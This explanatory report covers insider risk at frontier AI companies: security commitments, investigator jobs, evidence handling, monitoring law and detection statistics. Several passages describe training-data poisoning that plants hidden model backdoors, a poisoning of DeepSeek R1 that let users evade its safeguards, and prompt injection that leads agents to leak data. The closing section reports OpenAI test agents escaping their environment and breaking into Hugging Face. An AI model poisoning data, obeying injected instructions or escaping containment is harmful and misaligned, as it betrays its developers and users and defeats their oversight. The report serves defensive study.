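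Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists this among the commitments Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do. The company also aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. But rud.is (2026), a blog that examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, says that after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

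Anthropic's most ambitious proposals on insider threats are recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. They apply once AI can replace a company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. At that point, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use its systems to cause a catastrophe. The developer would have to restrict everyone, including the chief executive, and control the model versions that staff use internally. Those versions may have fewer safeguards than the public ones, and an insider with access could misuse them without copying any files.

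OpenAI's commitments are less specific about insiders. Its Preparedness Framework requires extra security during development for models that have reached "Critical" capability or are expected to, even if OpenAI never releases them. This matters because employees can use a model long before customers can. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that OpenAI gives few details about the extra security, and that a dangerous internal model might not reach the Critical threshold or might never be tested for it.

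Google DeepMind's 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's scale and recommends higher security levels for more dangerous capabilities. This makes its aims easier to compare with RAND's controls, including those for insiders. But the recommended levels are targets, and outsiders can't tell from them how many people at Google can copy a model today.

### Preventing tampering

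A company can meet RAND's standards for protecting weights and still be vulnerable to an insider who alters a model, because RAND's levels concern only theft. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that nobody has produced an equivalent scale for tampering. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is easier to detect because a company that tests its models regularly should notice a drop in performance, but testers may never try the phrase that triggers a subverted model.

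Tampering with training data may require very few changes. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. These models are much smaller than the best current ones, but the number of documents needed didn't seem to grow with model size. If a training set contains a billion documents, 250 of them malicious, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 0.25% chance of seeing any of the malicious ones.

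An outsider can attempt this without any access. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. An insider would have an easier job because he could add documents after the company's filters had run, or choose the smaller sets of examples that developers use late in training to shape a model's behaviour. He could also edit the instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, which would take effect immediately without any training.

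Two-person approval protects against tampering much better than limits on outgoing data do, provided it covers training data, safety tests and a chatbot's instructions as well as code. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend records of where data came from and logs that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trace a suspicious change to an account. RAND suggests regularly comparing security software with a protected reference copy. A company could do the same with a finished model to check that it is still running the weights it approved. This doesn't work for a newly trained model, because there is no earlier, correct version to compare it with.

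Reviewing every change to training data would slow research considerably, since teams adjust their data all the time. A company could let researchers experiment freely on small models that it will never release, and require a second person's approval only for data that goes into a product. Unreviewed data could still end up in a product if someone later reused an experimental dataset without getting that approval.

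### AI agents that use staff permissions

AI agents weaken least privilege when they search a company's email, documents and code with an employee's permissions. Most employees can open far more files than they ever read, and the time needed to look through them has provided some accidental protection. An agent can search them all in minutes and summarise what it finds, so a curious or malicious employee no longer needs to know where a secret is. An outsider could also hide instructions in a document or email to try to make an agent send out confidential material. The logs might then show only the name of an employee who had asked an innocent question. A company can reduce these risks by giving each agent its own account, with access only to what the task needs, and by requiring a person's approval before the agent sends anything outside. These limits would make agents less convenient, and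 an agent that can't see everything its user can will sometimes miss the right answer.

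## What does an insider risk investigator do?

An insider risk investigator looks into suspicious activity by employees, contractors and suppliers' staff, and reports the findings to the people who decide what to do about it. Many investigators also help design the alerts that flag such activity and teach staff what to report. AI companies employ investigators as well as limiting access, because access limits can't stop people from misusing files they need for their jobs.

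### The job at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI was advertising for an investigator by mid-January 2024, according to Futurism, and later removed the listing. OpenAI's *Insider Risk Investigator* described the job as part of the company's "commitment to the White House". In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies had promised the Biden administration to protect unreleased model weights from insiders as well as hackers. Futurism instead connected the job with leaks during the attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The dates fit both explanations, and both may be true.

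The investigator would combine data from different systems to find threats, look into suspicious activity with the legal and personnel departments, oversee controls on outgoing data, and train staff. OpenAI also advertised more specialised versions of the job:

- OpenAI's *Technical Insider Risk Investigator*, posted in August 2024, has nearly the same duties without the staff training.
- OpenAI's *Open Source Insider Risk Investigator* is for someone who searches public records, news and social media, partly for signs that a foreign government is involved in theft. "Open source" here means publicly available information, not software.
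- OpenAI's *Insider Risk Detection Engineer* is for someone who builds alerts and plans the response to them, as well as leading investigations.

Some of OpenAI's other job advertisements cover more than staff and computers. *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026) describes an investigator who would run months-long cases that also involve suppliers and outside attackers. Candidates need a US security clearance or must be willing and eligible to get one. *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* describes an investigator who would trace leaks and thefts of unreleased hardware, partly through shipping and purchasing records. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* describes a separate engineer who would tune the alerts and supply evidence to investigators.

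Anthropic has advertised a more general job. In 2025, its *Insider Risk Investigator* listing emphasised examining phones and computers, and said the job's purpose was to protect "IP and trade secrets". By February 2026, the company was recruiting for *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence*, whose duties include interviewing employees, analysing logs and watching for outsiders who target staff. The investigator would also use Claude to speed up the work.

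| Post | Experience required | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first investigator | 3 years or more | $225,000–275,000 |
| OpenAI, senior global investigator | 8 years or more | $230,400–500,000 |
| OpenAI, hardware investigator | 8 years or more | $288,000–425,000 |
| OpenAI, detection and response engineer | 5 years or more | $266,000–385,000 |
| Anthropic, 2025 investigator | 8 years or more, with 5 of interviewing | $220,000–275,000 |
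| Anthropic, technical and human intelligence | 8 years or more, with 5 of interviewing; 5–8 and 3–5 in another version | $245,000–305,000 |

Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* is the less demanding version of the job, and it adds sorting alerts to the duties. In a copy of the listing from August 2026, Anthropic kept the salary the same and asked for at least a year or two of private-sector experience. This suggests that the company was getting applicants from government who had never worked in a business, though it gave no reason for the requirement.

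The advertisements show that both companies want people who can question employees as well as read logs. OpenAI's hardware post also suggests that the company worries about leaks of prototypes, not just of AI research. But a change of wording is weak evidence that the threat has changed. Anthropic may have stopped emphasising device examination because it had already hired someone to do it. Outsiders also can't tell from the advertisements how many investigators either company employs, how many cases they open or how fairly they treat people.

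### Sources of evidence

Investigators rely on several kinds of security software, though the evidence from each can be misleading. One kind collects logs from many systems so that an analyst can search them together. Data loss prevention software records or blocks data transfers, and other programs record activity on each laptop.

| Source | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | Which account opened, copied or deleted a file | Another person or an AI agent may have used the account |
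| File transfers | The size, time and destination of a transfer | The person may have renamed or converted the file |
| Door records | When a badge opened a door | A colleague may have been carrying the badge |
| Messages on company accounts | Plans, requests and explanations | The reader may miss a joke or an earlier conversation |
| Public records and social media | A second job, a new company or a conference talk | Two people may have the same name |
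| Interviews | Reasons, and events that no system recorded | People lie, forget or agree with leading questions |

Changing a file's format can make its transfer harder to recognise. Linwei Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024). Software that looked for the original files would not have found them in the upload, so an investigator would have needed to connect the new PDFs with what Ding had been reading.

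Several weak pieces of evidence can be persuasive together. *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan that combines footage of him near the conference room with questions he allegedly asked a workplace tool about where executives met. After the recorder was found, a camera inside the room also filmed him allegedly checking behind the television, where the device had been. An engineer might have an innocent reason to walk past a room or ask who uses it, but an innocent explanation for all three actions is harder to find.

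The same case shows the risk of reading too much into missing evidence. OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card, but prosecutors later said there were 540 recordings.

### How behaviour analytics raises an alert

Some alerts come from fixed rules, such as Google's check for an employee's badge and login being used in different places. Such rules work when the behaviour would be strange for almost anyone. There is no equivalent rule for large downloads, because one engineer might normally download 20 gigabytes in a morning, while a lawyer might take a year to download that much.

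Behaviour analytics therefore compares people with their own past and with colleagues who do similar work. A simple version works like this:

1. The software counts something each day, such as how many gigabytes a person downloads.
2. It calculates a baseline from the last few months, consisting of the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the daily figure usually varies.
3. It scores each new day by how many standard deviations it is above the average.
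4. It checks whether the person's colleagues had a similar day.
5. It adds points for other events and sends an alert if the total passes a threshold.

Suppose an engineer downloads 2 gigabytes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A day of 20 gigabytes scores (20 − 2) ÷ 1.5 = 12, far above a typical threshold of 3. Daily downloads don't follow a bell curve, under which a score of 12 would practically never happen by chance. Most days are quiet, and setting up a new laptop can produce a huge download. Software that allows for this skewed pattern by working with logarithms might give the same day a score of just under 4, which is still unusual but much less extreme.

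Companies choose the points for other events largely by judgement. One company might give 50 points for the download and 30 for handing in notice, then send a routine alert at 50 and mark any total above 75 as urgent. Training the software on past thefts might work better, but few examples exist. PNNL's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a US national laboratory's report on nuclear facilities, lists scarce data among the main difficulties of detecting insiders.

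A slow theft can also go unnoticed if the baseline keeps updating, because each increase becomes part of it. Someone who downloads 5% more each week will be downloading ten times the original amount after about 47 weeks, without any week looking very different from the one before. New employees have no history, so the software can only compare them with colleagues.

### An invented case: the first alert

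Peter, an engineer, normally downloads about 2 gigabytes a day, but one Tuesday he downloads 20. He will resign a week later, but nobody at the company knows this yet.

An analyst receives a routine alert on Wednesday and decides whether to open a case. Without contacting Peter or his colleagues, she first looks for an innocent explanation, such as a new laptop, a new project or an automatic backup. She finds that 17 of the 20 gigabytes are test data for an experiment his manager assigned, so she closes the alert.

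Her explanation is correct but doesn't account for 3 gigabytes. Analysts with a long queue are likely to accept a partial explanation like this, because one good reason for a download makes the rest seem harmless. They can also make the opposite mistake and treat an unusual number as proof, then start a rumour by asking his team about him.

Peter resigns the following Tuesday. The software adds 30 points and marks the case as urgent, and an investigator checks the other 3 gigabytes. They include 40 documents about training methods, which Peter uploaded to a personal cloud account on the evening of the download. His resignation makes theft more likely, but many departing employees collect their personal files or samples of their work.

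### Preserving the evidence

The investigator asks a company lawyer to approve a hold, an instruction to stop deleting relevant records. If the company keeps its transfer logs for 30 days and the upload happened seven days ago, the hold must take effect within the next 23 days to preserve the record of the upload.

An examiner then makes an exact copy of Peter's laptop and calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. Everyone who handles the evidence signs a record of when they had it and what they did with it. Lawyers call this the chain of custody, and Anthropic's 2025 advertisement listed it among the investigator's duties. The most likely mistakes come from haste. A manager may open files on the laptop, which can change the dates stored with them, or the IT department may wipe the machine for its next user.

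The head of security and Peter's director also have to decide whether to cut off his access. Doing it now prevents more copying, but may alert him and lead him to delete what he has. The choice is easier with someone who has resigned, since the company can remove him from sensitive projects without accusing him of anything.

### Widening or closing the inquiry

The head of the insider risk team decides how far to look, with advice from the lawyer, and writes down a specific question: did Peter move documents about training methods out of the company in the last year? This question justifies searching a year of transfers, but not reading all of Peter's messages. Google had not searched a year of transfers when it first closed its inquiry into Ding.

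The team searches for earlier uploads and finds none. If his manager had asked him to put the documents in that account, the team could now close the case. If he had sent them to someone at a rival, the team would widen the inquiry to include the recipient's contacts inside the company.

Investigators who already suspect someone tend to notice evidence that supports their suspicion. For example, an employee once wrote to a friend at work that it was "time to rob the bank". The message looks incriminating on its own, but the one before it was about a board game. A second investigator who hasn't worked on the case can look for the most plausible innocent explanation of the evidence.

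The personnel department may know something that changes the risk of continuing the investigation. For example, if Peter complained about his manager two months ago, he could argue that the company is retaliating. The lawyer should then check whether the law protects his complaint, and whether the company would have investigated anyone else who uploaded the same files.

### The interview

The investigator conducts the interview while someone from the personnel department takes notes. If the company's lawyer attends, she should tell Peter that she represents the company and not him. The investigator starts with an open question about what he did with last week's downloads, and shows him the log only after he has answered, because he could otherwise fit his story to it.

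Peter says he wanted examples of his own work. This is believable, but Ding gave Google much the same explanation. The investigator can test Peter's explanation by checking who wrote the documents. Colleagues wrote six of the 40. Peter may have been careless about those six, or they may have been the ones he wanted. He wrote the other 34, but they also belong to the company.

An interviewer can easily mistake nerves for guilt, or pressure an innocent person into agreeing with her by claiming to have proof already. An investigator also shouldn't rely on a signed promise from Peter that he has deleted everything. With his permission, an examiner could check whether he shared the files, keep a sealed copy as evidence and watch him delete the rest.

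### Choosing an outcome

The investigator reports what Peter did and how certain the evidence is, and other people choose the consequence.

| Outcome | When it would suit Peter's case | Who decides | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | His manager had approved the upload | Head of the insider risk team | Leaving the suspicion on his personnel file |
| Warning | He made a mistake and returned everything | His manager and the personnel department | Believing an incomplete account of what he took |
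| Dismissal before his notice ends | He knew that he was breaking the rules | A senior manager, with legal and personnel advice | Treating him more harshly than a popular colleague |
| Civil suit | He won't return the files or has started using them | The company's chief lawyer | Suing over skills he is free to use |
| Referral to the FBI | He appears to have stolen secrets deliberately | The chief lawyer and chief executive | Waiting until he has left the country, or reporting an employment dispute as a crime |

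A company can choose more than one of these. If Peter cooperates and the examiner finds that he shared nothing, supervising the deletion and ending his access early are probably enough. A lawsuit would be expensive and draw attention to the documents.

A company can refer a case to the FBI, which has much stronger investigative powers. Google could see from its logs that Ding had uploaded files, but the FBI used a warrant to search the contents of his personal accounts. After a referral, the company loses control of the case, because prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. If agents direct the company's searches, those searches may also be subject to the constitutional limits on government searches.

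### Safeguards

Investigators are themselves insiders with unusually wide access. One who can search everybody's messages could look up a former partner or warn a friend. A company can reduce this risk, and the risk of harming innocent staff, with a few rules:

- **A reason for each search.** The investigator records what she is looking for before she looks. For private-seeming material such as messages, a lawyer also has to agree.
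- **Limited access to the file.** Peter's manager may need to know that he can't work on a project, but not what he wrote to his doctor from a work account.
- **Separate decisions.** An investigator who has spent a month on a case may want it to end in a dismissal, so someone else should decide.
- **Records.** A log of every search lets an auditor ask why someone made it. The company should also set a date for deleting files on people it has cleared.
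- **A right to answer.** Peter should see the main evidence and be able to correct it before anyone decides, unless this would let him destroy something.

Investigators also need to be careful about what they count as a warning sign. The cybersecurity company Trellix's *Insider Risk Policy* (2026) lists financial matters, alcohol and personal conduct as risk indicators, alongside technical activity. Debt could make someone easier to bribe, but it isn't evidence that they copied a file.

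AI companies have an additional problem because employees and their families may use the company's own chatbot at home. The complaint against Alfozan cites questions about recording audio that came from a chatbot account associated with his wife, though the Los Angeles Times doesn't name the chatbot. An AI company could sensibly forbid its insider risk team to open private accounts. Access would then go through the team that handles abuse by customers or require a court order.

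### What the law allows

US law gives companies wide freedom to monitor their own systems. The federal ban on intercepting communications doesn't apply if one person in the conversation consents, so companies usually have new staff accept a monitoring policy. Companies can also generally read messages stored on their own systems. But an investigator who logs in to an employee's personal email without permission may break the law, even if the password is saved on the employee's work laptop.

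States add their own limits. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. California bans recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it agrees, so the investigator can't secretly record Peter's interview there. Federal labour law also restricts spying on staff organising over pay or working conditions. Under federal law, an employer can in some circumstances ask someone it reasonably suspects of theft to take a lie-detector test, but it can't dismiss them just for refusing.

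Peter has few legal rights to a fair internal process in the United States, where most private employers can dismiss staff without proving misconduct. If the company hires an outside firm to investigate him and dismisses him because of the firm's report, federal law requires the company to give him a summary of the report, but only after the dismissal. He depends on company policy for most of the safeguards.

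Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a lawful basis for monitoring employees, must normally tell them about it and may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. It usually can't rely on an employee's consent, because someone who might lose their job isn't free to refuse. The GDPR also restricts important decisions made only by software, so a company couldn't automatically dismiss Peter because of a risk score.

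Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights show the limits on monitoring employees. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The court ruled that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because Romanian judges hadn't checked whether he knew in advance how closely the company might monitor him. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the court accepted ten days of hidden filming in a supermarket whose manager had good reason to suspect serious theft. Secret monitoring can therefore be lawful, but the employer must have a real suspicion and limit the monitoring in time and place.

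National rules can be stricter. If Peter worked in Munich and his office had a works council, which represents employees, the company would need the council's agreement before introducing behaviour analytics. The company would also have to hear Peter's side before dismissing him on suspicion alone.

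## How well does monitoring catch insiders?

Most of the people monitoring software flags are innocent, because thieves are so rare. Personality tests for applicants have the same problem, but monitoring software repeats its checks, so its false alerts keep adding up.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are stealing from it. Its software flags 95% of thieves and 1% of everyone else.

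| | Thieves | Innocent staff |
|---|---|---|
| In the company | 5 | 4,995 |
| Flagged | About 5 | About 50 |

About 9% of the people flagged are thieves. If the software checks everyone weekly with the same error rate, it produces about 2,600 false alerts a year. If each thief steals in only one week of the year, about one alert in 550 is correct. Spending two hours on each alert would take about 5,200 hours a year, the full-time work of about three analysts.

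If false alarms occurred at random, 41% of innocent staff would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, some people, such as engineers who regularly move large files, would be flagged more often than others.

Catching all five thieves instead of 95% of them would hardly change these results. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would help much more, because about half of those flagged in a single check would then be thieves. But the usual way to cut it is to raise the threshold for an alert, which lets more thieves through.

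### Combining signals

A company could send an alert only when two different signals agree. Suppose the second is as accurate as the first, so it also catches 95% of the thieves the first caught. The benefit then depends on how often the second also flags the innocent employees the first flagged.

| Share of the 50 false alerts that the second signal repeats | False alerts left | Share of those flagged who are thieves |
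|---|---|---|
| 1% (the signals are independent) | 0.5 | 90% |
| 20% | 10 | 31% |
| 50% | 25 | 15% |

Signals are rarely independent, because one innocent event can set off several of them. An engineer who joins a new project downloads more, opens documents she has never seen before and works late. Three alerts about her amount to one piece of evidence. A large upload combined with an undisclosed outside company is stronger evidence, because few innocent events would explain both.

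Requiring two signals also gives a thief two chances to escape. Someone who photographs a few pages on a screen might trigger neither.

### How often do insiders cause breaches?

Three widely used sources measure different things. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) surveys organisations that had suffered insider incidents, and CERT collects court cases.

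| Source | Who pays | Where the cases come from | Who counts as an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Verizon, which also sells security services | Almost 100 contributors, including investigators, police and insurers | Current employees, contractors and interns |
| Ponemon Institute | DTEX, which sells insider risk software | Interviews with 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations | Staff and contractors, plus outsiders who use stolen logins |
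| CERT | Largely the US Defense Department | Public court records | People convicted or found liable |

Verizon found insiders involved in 12% of breaches, down from 18% the year before. Most of these were mistakes, such as sending data to the wrong person. Mistakes caused 1,750 breaches, about 8% of the total, and deliberate misuse of access caused 766, about 3%. The motive in 60% of misuse breaches was convenience, as when someone emails files to a personal account to work from home. Money was the motive in 33% and espionage in 4%.

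Insiders' share of breaches could have fallen from 18% to 12% without any improvement in their behaviour, because the share also falls when outsiders break in more often. Verizon attributes some of the recent decline in misuse to changes in which organisations contribute data and how well they detect malicious insiders. Its report can include only breaches that someone noticed and that reached a contributor.

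Ponemon Institute attributes 53% of insider incidents to negligence, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to stolen logins. These figures can't be compared directly with Verizon's 12%, which is a share of all breaches. Verizon would also class the stolen logins as attacks by outsiders. Without them, malicious insiders account for 34% of Ponemon's incidents. Misuse makes up 30% of Verizon's combined total of misuse and errors, so in both sources carelessness is about twice as common as deliberate wrongdoing.

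Verizon also counts former employees as outsiders, although CISA's definition of an insider includes them. If Apple is right that Chang Liu downloaded its files after leaving, Verizon would attribute the theft to an external attacker.

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), which DTEX hosts, says companies with an insider risk programme avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. Companies that can afford such a programme may differ from others in many ways, so the programme may not be the cause. The survey's sponsor also has an interest in the results. The survey can't show how common insider incidents are, because it left out organisations that hadn't had one. Its figures are also inconsistent, since an average of 25 incidents at each of 354 organisations would come to about 8,850, but the survey reports 7,490.

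In surveys by CERT and its partners, 41% of organisations reported an insider incident in 2004 and 45% did in 2017, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022). The share stayed between 34% and 55% in the years between. This is some evidence against the common claim that the problem keeps growing, though the data end before today's AI companies became prominent.

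CERT's court cases are more useful for studying how insiders act than how often they do. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) drew its statistics from American cases, mainly in federal criminal courts. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) found that 20% of malicious insiders in its cases worked for or as a trusted business partner, such as a contractor. A company that monitored only its own employees would have missed these insiders.

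The Software Engineering Institute lists email as the most common way insiders took data, with 141 cases, followed by removable drives (90), paper (80), the web (61) and speech (42). Network monitoring software would miss speech and probably paper.

### How long does detection take?

The figure that companies quote most often, 67 days, is the average time taken to contain an insider incident in the Ponemon survey, down from 81 a year earlier. It doesn't measure the time taken to detect one, which can be very different. Google collected Linwei Ding's laptop six days after the tip about his presentation in Beijing, but about 19 months after his first upload, so a survey that counted from the tip would make Google's response look quick.

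Average time to detection covers only thefts that have been discovered. If a company starts finding old thefts because its monitoring has improved, its average will rise.

Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of people with access to the most sensitive data when they resign or lose their jobs. It says this fairly cheap check "has caught numerous breaches in our dataset", but gives no number. A smaller share of alerts should be false than when monitoring all staff, because thieves are probably much more common among people leaving. If the five thieves were all among 500 people who left in a year, the same software would flag about five thieves and five innocent people.

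Software is probably better at catching careless staff, who have no reason to hide what they are doing. In Verizon's data from leak-detection software, unapproved use of AI tools is now the third most common non-malicious insider action, up fourfold in a year. Staff most often sent these tools source code, and 3.2% of the events involved research or technical documents.

### Detection research and the CERT dataset

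Researchers have proposed many machine-learning systems for finding insiders, but companies rarely share records of what their staff do. Most studies therefore use the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, which describes the logins, emails, file use and web browsing of an imaginary company. *Insight-LLM* (2025) gives the make-up of the two versions it used:

| | Version 4.2 | Version 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 2,000 |
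| Malicious employees | 70 (7%) | 99 (5%) |
| Recorded activities | 32.8 million | 79.9 million |
| Malicious activities | 7,316 | 10,306 |

Thieves are far more common in this company than in the example above, where they were 0.1% of staff. Software that catches 95% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of other people would flag about 67 thieves and nine innocent employees in version 4.2. So 88% of those flagged would be guilty, compared with 9% for the same software in the example.

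Studies that score individual activities instead of people have the opposite problem, since only about one activity in 4,500 in version 4.2 is malicious. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM with Explicit and Implicit Graph* (2025) had 84 malicious sequences of activity to learn from in version 5.2, against 146,721 normal ones. *MambaITD* (2025) addressed this shortage by generating artificial examples of malicious behaviour for training. These can help software learn the kinds of theft that the dataset's designers thought of, but not the kinds they left out.

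The dataset's simulation of innocent employees is a bigger problem. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) points out that the designers generated normal behaviour by random sampling, which makes it much more predictable than that of real staff. Software tested on the dataset may therefore raise far more false alerts in a real company. Even on such data, the paper says, studies often report false positive rates of around 1%, which would be unusable at a company of Google's size.

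The simulated records also cover only 2010 and 2011. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which offers a newer synthetic dataset as a replacement, notes that the records contain no workplace chat or discussions of code changes. At an AI company, much of the useful evidence would be in those conversations.

Testing on later months doesn't solve this, because those months come from the same fictional company. *Insight-LLM* and *RMSL* (2025) trained their systems on the first year of data and tested them on the remaining months, which is a sensible way to check whether a system works on later data.

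Combining evidence seems to help, at least in simulation. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) cut false alerts on version 4.2 of the dataset from about 80 a day to about six by requiring support from several kinds of record. At the same rate per employee, a company with 5,000 staff would still get about 11,500 false alerts a year. The study calls the dataset "real", but it is simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work in an actual company.

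### Google's test on its own staff

The best public evidence from a real company is about Facade, a system that Google has used to look for insiders since 2018. Facade checks whether a particular person would be expected to open a particular document, database table or internal website, rather than looking for large downloads.

Facade describes each person by their role and the colleagues they meet, review code with or share a manager with. It describes each document by who has opened it before. The developers had few real thefts to train it on, so they made artificial anomalies by pairing one person's description with something that a different person had opened. For example, they might pair a lawyer with a chip designer's blueprint. Facade learned to tell these false pairs from the real ones.

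Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this training ranks events by a quantity called lift:

lift = (how often people in this position open the document) ÷ (how often anyone opens it)

Suppose the blueprint accounts for one in 10,000 of all document openings at the company, one in 100 of those by chip designers, and one in a million of those by lawyers. The lift is 100 for a designer and 0.01 for a lawyer, so Facade would rate the lawyer's access as suspicious. Opening a rarely read document isn't suspicious in itself; it depends on who opens it.

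Facade takes two further steps to reduce the number of alerts. It ignores an unusual event if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, since they probably had a shared business reason. This assumes that insiders seldom work in teams. Facade also groups each person's unusual events so that an analyst can judge them together.

To test Facade, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some looked for AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Investigators then matched 980 recorded events to the simulated attacks, 325 of them from the search for AI research, and checked whether Facade could pick out the attackers from everyone else at Google.

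Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade could find attackers while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.01% of staff per day. For 100,000 employees, that is at most ten false alerts a day, the number they thought analysts could handle. They also report that in its first weeks of use, Facade uncovered several serious incidents that nobody had suspected, but they don't say how many.

This is much stronger evidence than a result from the CERT dataset because the innocent staff were real. But volunteers with an interest in security played the thieves, and Google didn't let them take any data out. Fifteen people is also a small sample, so even a system that caught all 15 could plausibly miss almost one attacker in five. The developers, nearly all of whom worked at Google, ran the test themselves. They acknowledge that keeping false alerts so low means missing more attacks.

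Facade had been running for about four years when Ding began uploading Google's files. His job allowed him to read them, so his reading may have looked normal. The published version of Facade also doesn't score uploads to personal accounts. Such a system can be very good at detecting employees who browse another team's files but poor at detecting those who steal their own team's work.

### Can fair treatment prevent insider harm?

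Monitoring is meant to catch people who have already decided to do harm. CERT's researchers also study what they call positive deterrence, giving staff fewer reasons to harm the company. According to the Software Engineering Institute, a 2016 study investigated how the frequency of insider incidents related to how supported staff felt by the organisation, how engaged they were in their jobs, and how connected they felt to people at work.

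The idea is plausible, but a study of this kind can't settle it. Organisations that treat staff well might have fewer incidents because their staff are more loyal, or because the organisations are better run in general. Incidents could also lead to worse treatment, since a company that has just suffered a theft may restrict everyone's access and make staff feel distrusted.

A randomised trial would be more convincing but would need an enormous number of people. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff gave half of them better support, and this cut the rate of theft from one person in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The researchers would expect about one thief in the supported half and two or three in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. They would have to measure something more common, such as staff breaking data rules, and hope that it had the same causes as theft.

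CERT's cases give the idea some support. In one, a technical supervisor noticed without any software that a subcontractor was agitated and short-tempered, and raised concerns, but apparently nobody acted on them. The subcontractor's employer later dismissed him on a Friday without telling the government agency whose systems he ran. Over the weekend he used an unauthorised account to disable a server and change passwords, which put the agency's systems out of action for 12 hours and cost it $60,000. An early conversation might have helped, but telling the agency promptly about the dismissal and searching properly for unauthorised accounts would have been more reliable.

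Stress about work is also common in the collection. Dismissal was a factor in 375 cases and resignation in 245. But CERT recorded disgruntlement as a warning sign in only 57 cases, compared with 89 in which the insider went to work for a competitor. Kind managers would probably do little to stop someone who wants to start a rival company and nothing to stop a spy who joined under a false name.

Heavy monitoring could make matters worse. Staff who know software reads their messages may switch to personal phones, where the company can't see them. People who resent being watched may feel less loyalty, and they may be slower to report a stranger's approach if they expect to become suspects themselves. It is harder to say whether any of this leads to more theft. The effect probably depends on how the company responds to alerts. An analyst who quietly checks a project record and finds an innocent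 explanation does little harm, but a company that got thousands of false alerts a year and questioned everyone it flagged would soon have accused much of its staff.

### What is known about AI companies?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many insiders its monitoring catches or how many innocent people it flags. Google's test is the closest thing to a measurement at a frontier AI developer, but most of Google's staff do work other than AI development.

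If a smaller AI company with 5,000 staff matched Google's false-alert rate of 0.01% a day, it would get one false alert every two days, or about 180 a year, instead of the 2,600 in the first example. But it may not be able to match that rate, because Facade learned from a year of activity by more than 100,000 people. A fast-growing company has less history and many new employees who haven't yet met most of their colleagues.

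An open research culture makes insiders harder to detect. If researchers often read other teams' work, an insider who does the same won't stand out. Compartmentalisation would limit what one person can take and also make monitoring more accurate, because opening another group's files would be unusual.

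## What happens when staff share information for safety reasons?

Monitoring software can't show whether someone who shares a company's secrets wants to harm it or to make its products safer. Suppose a log shows that an engineer copied a report on a model's failures to her own laptop, then messaged someone outside the company. She could be selling the report to a rival, sending it to a regulator, or briefing an outside evaluator whom the company has invited to check its models for dangers. The log would look the same in each case. An investigator would have to find out who received the report, whether anyone had approved sharing it, and what she had removed from it before sharing it.

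### How OpenAI came to fire three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had "parted ways with three individuals" for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had all recently posted about the dangers of AI.

The most detailed account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is about to misbehave. Korbak and Balesni feared that new designs would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Balesni drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with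 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he then sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

Korbak had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigate the incident and made Korbak METR's main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says the two communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

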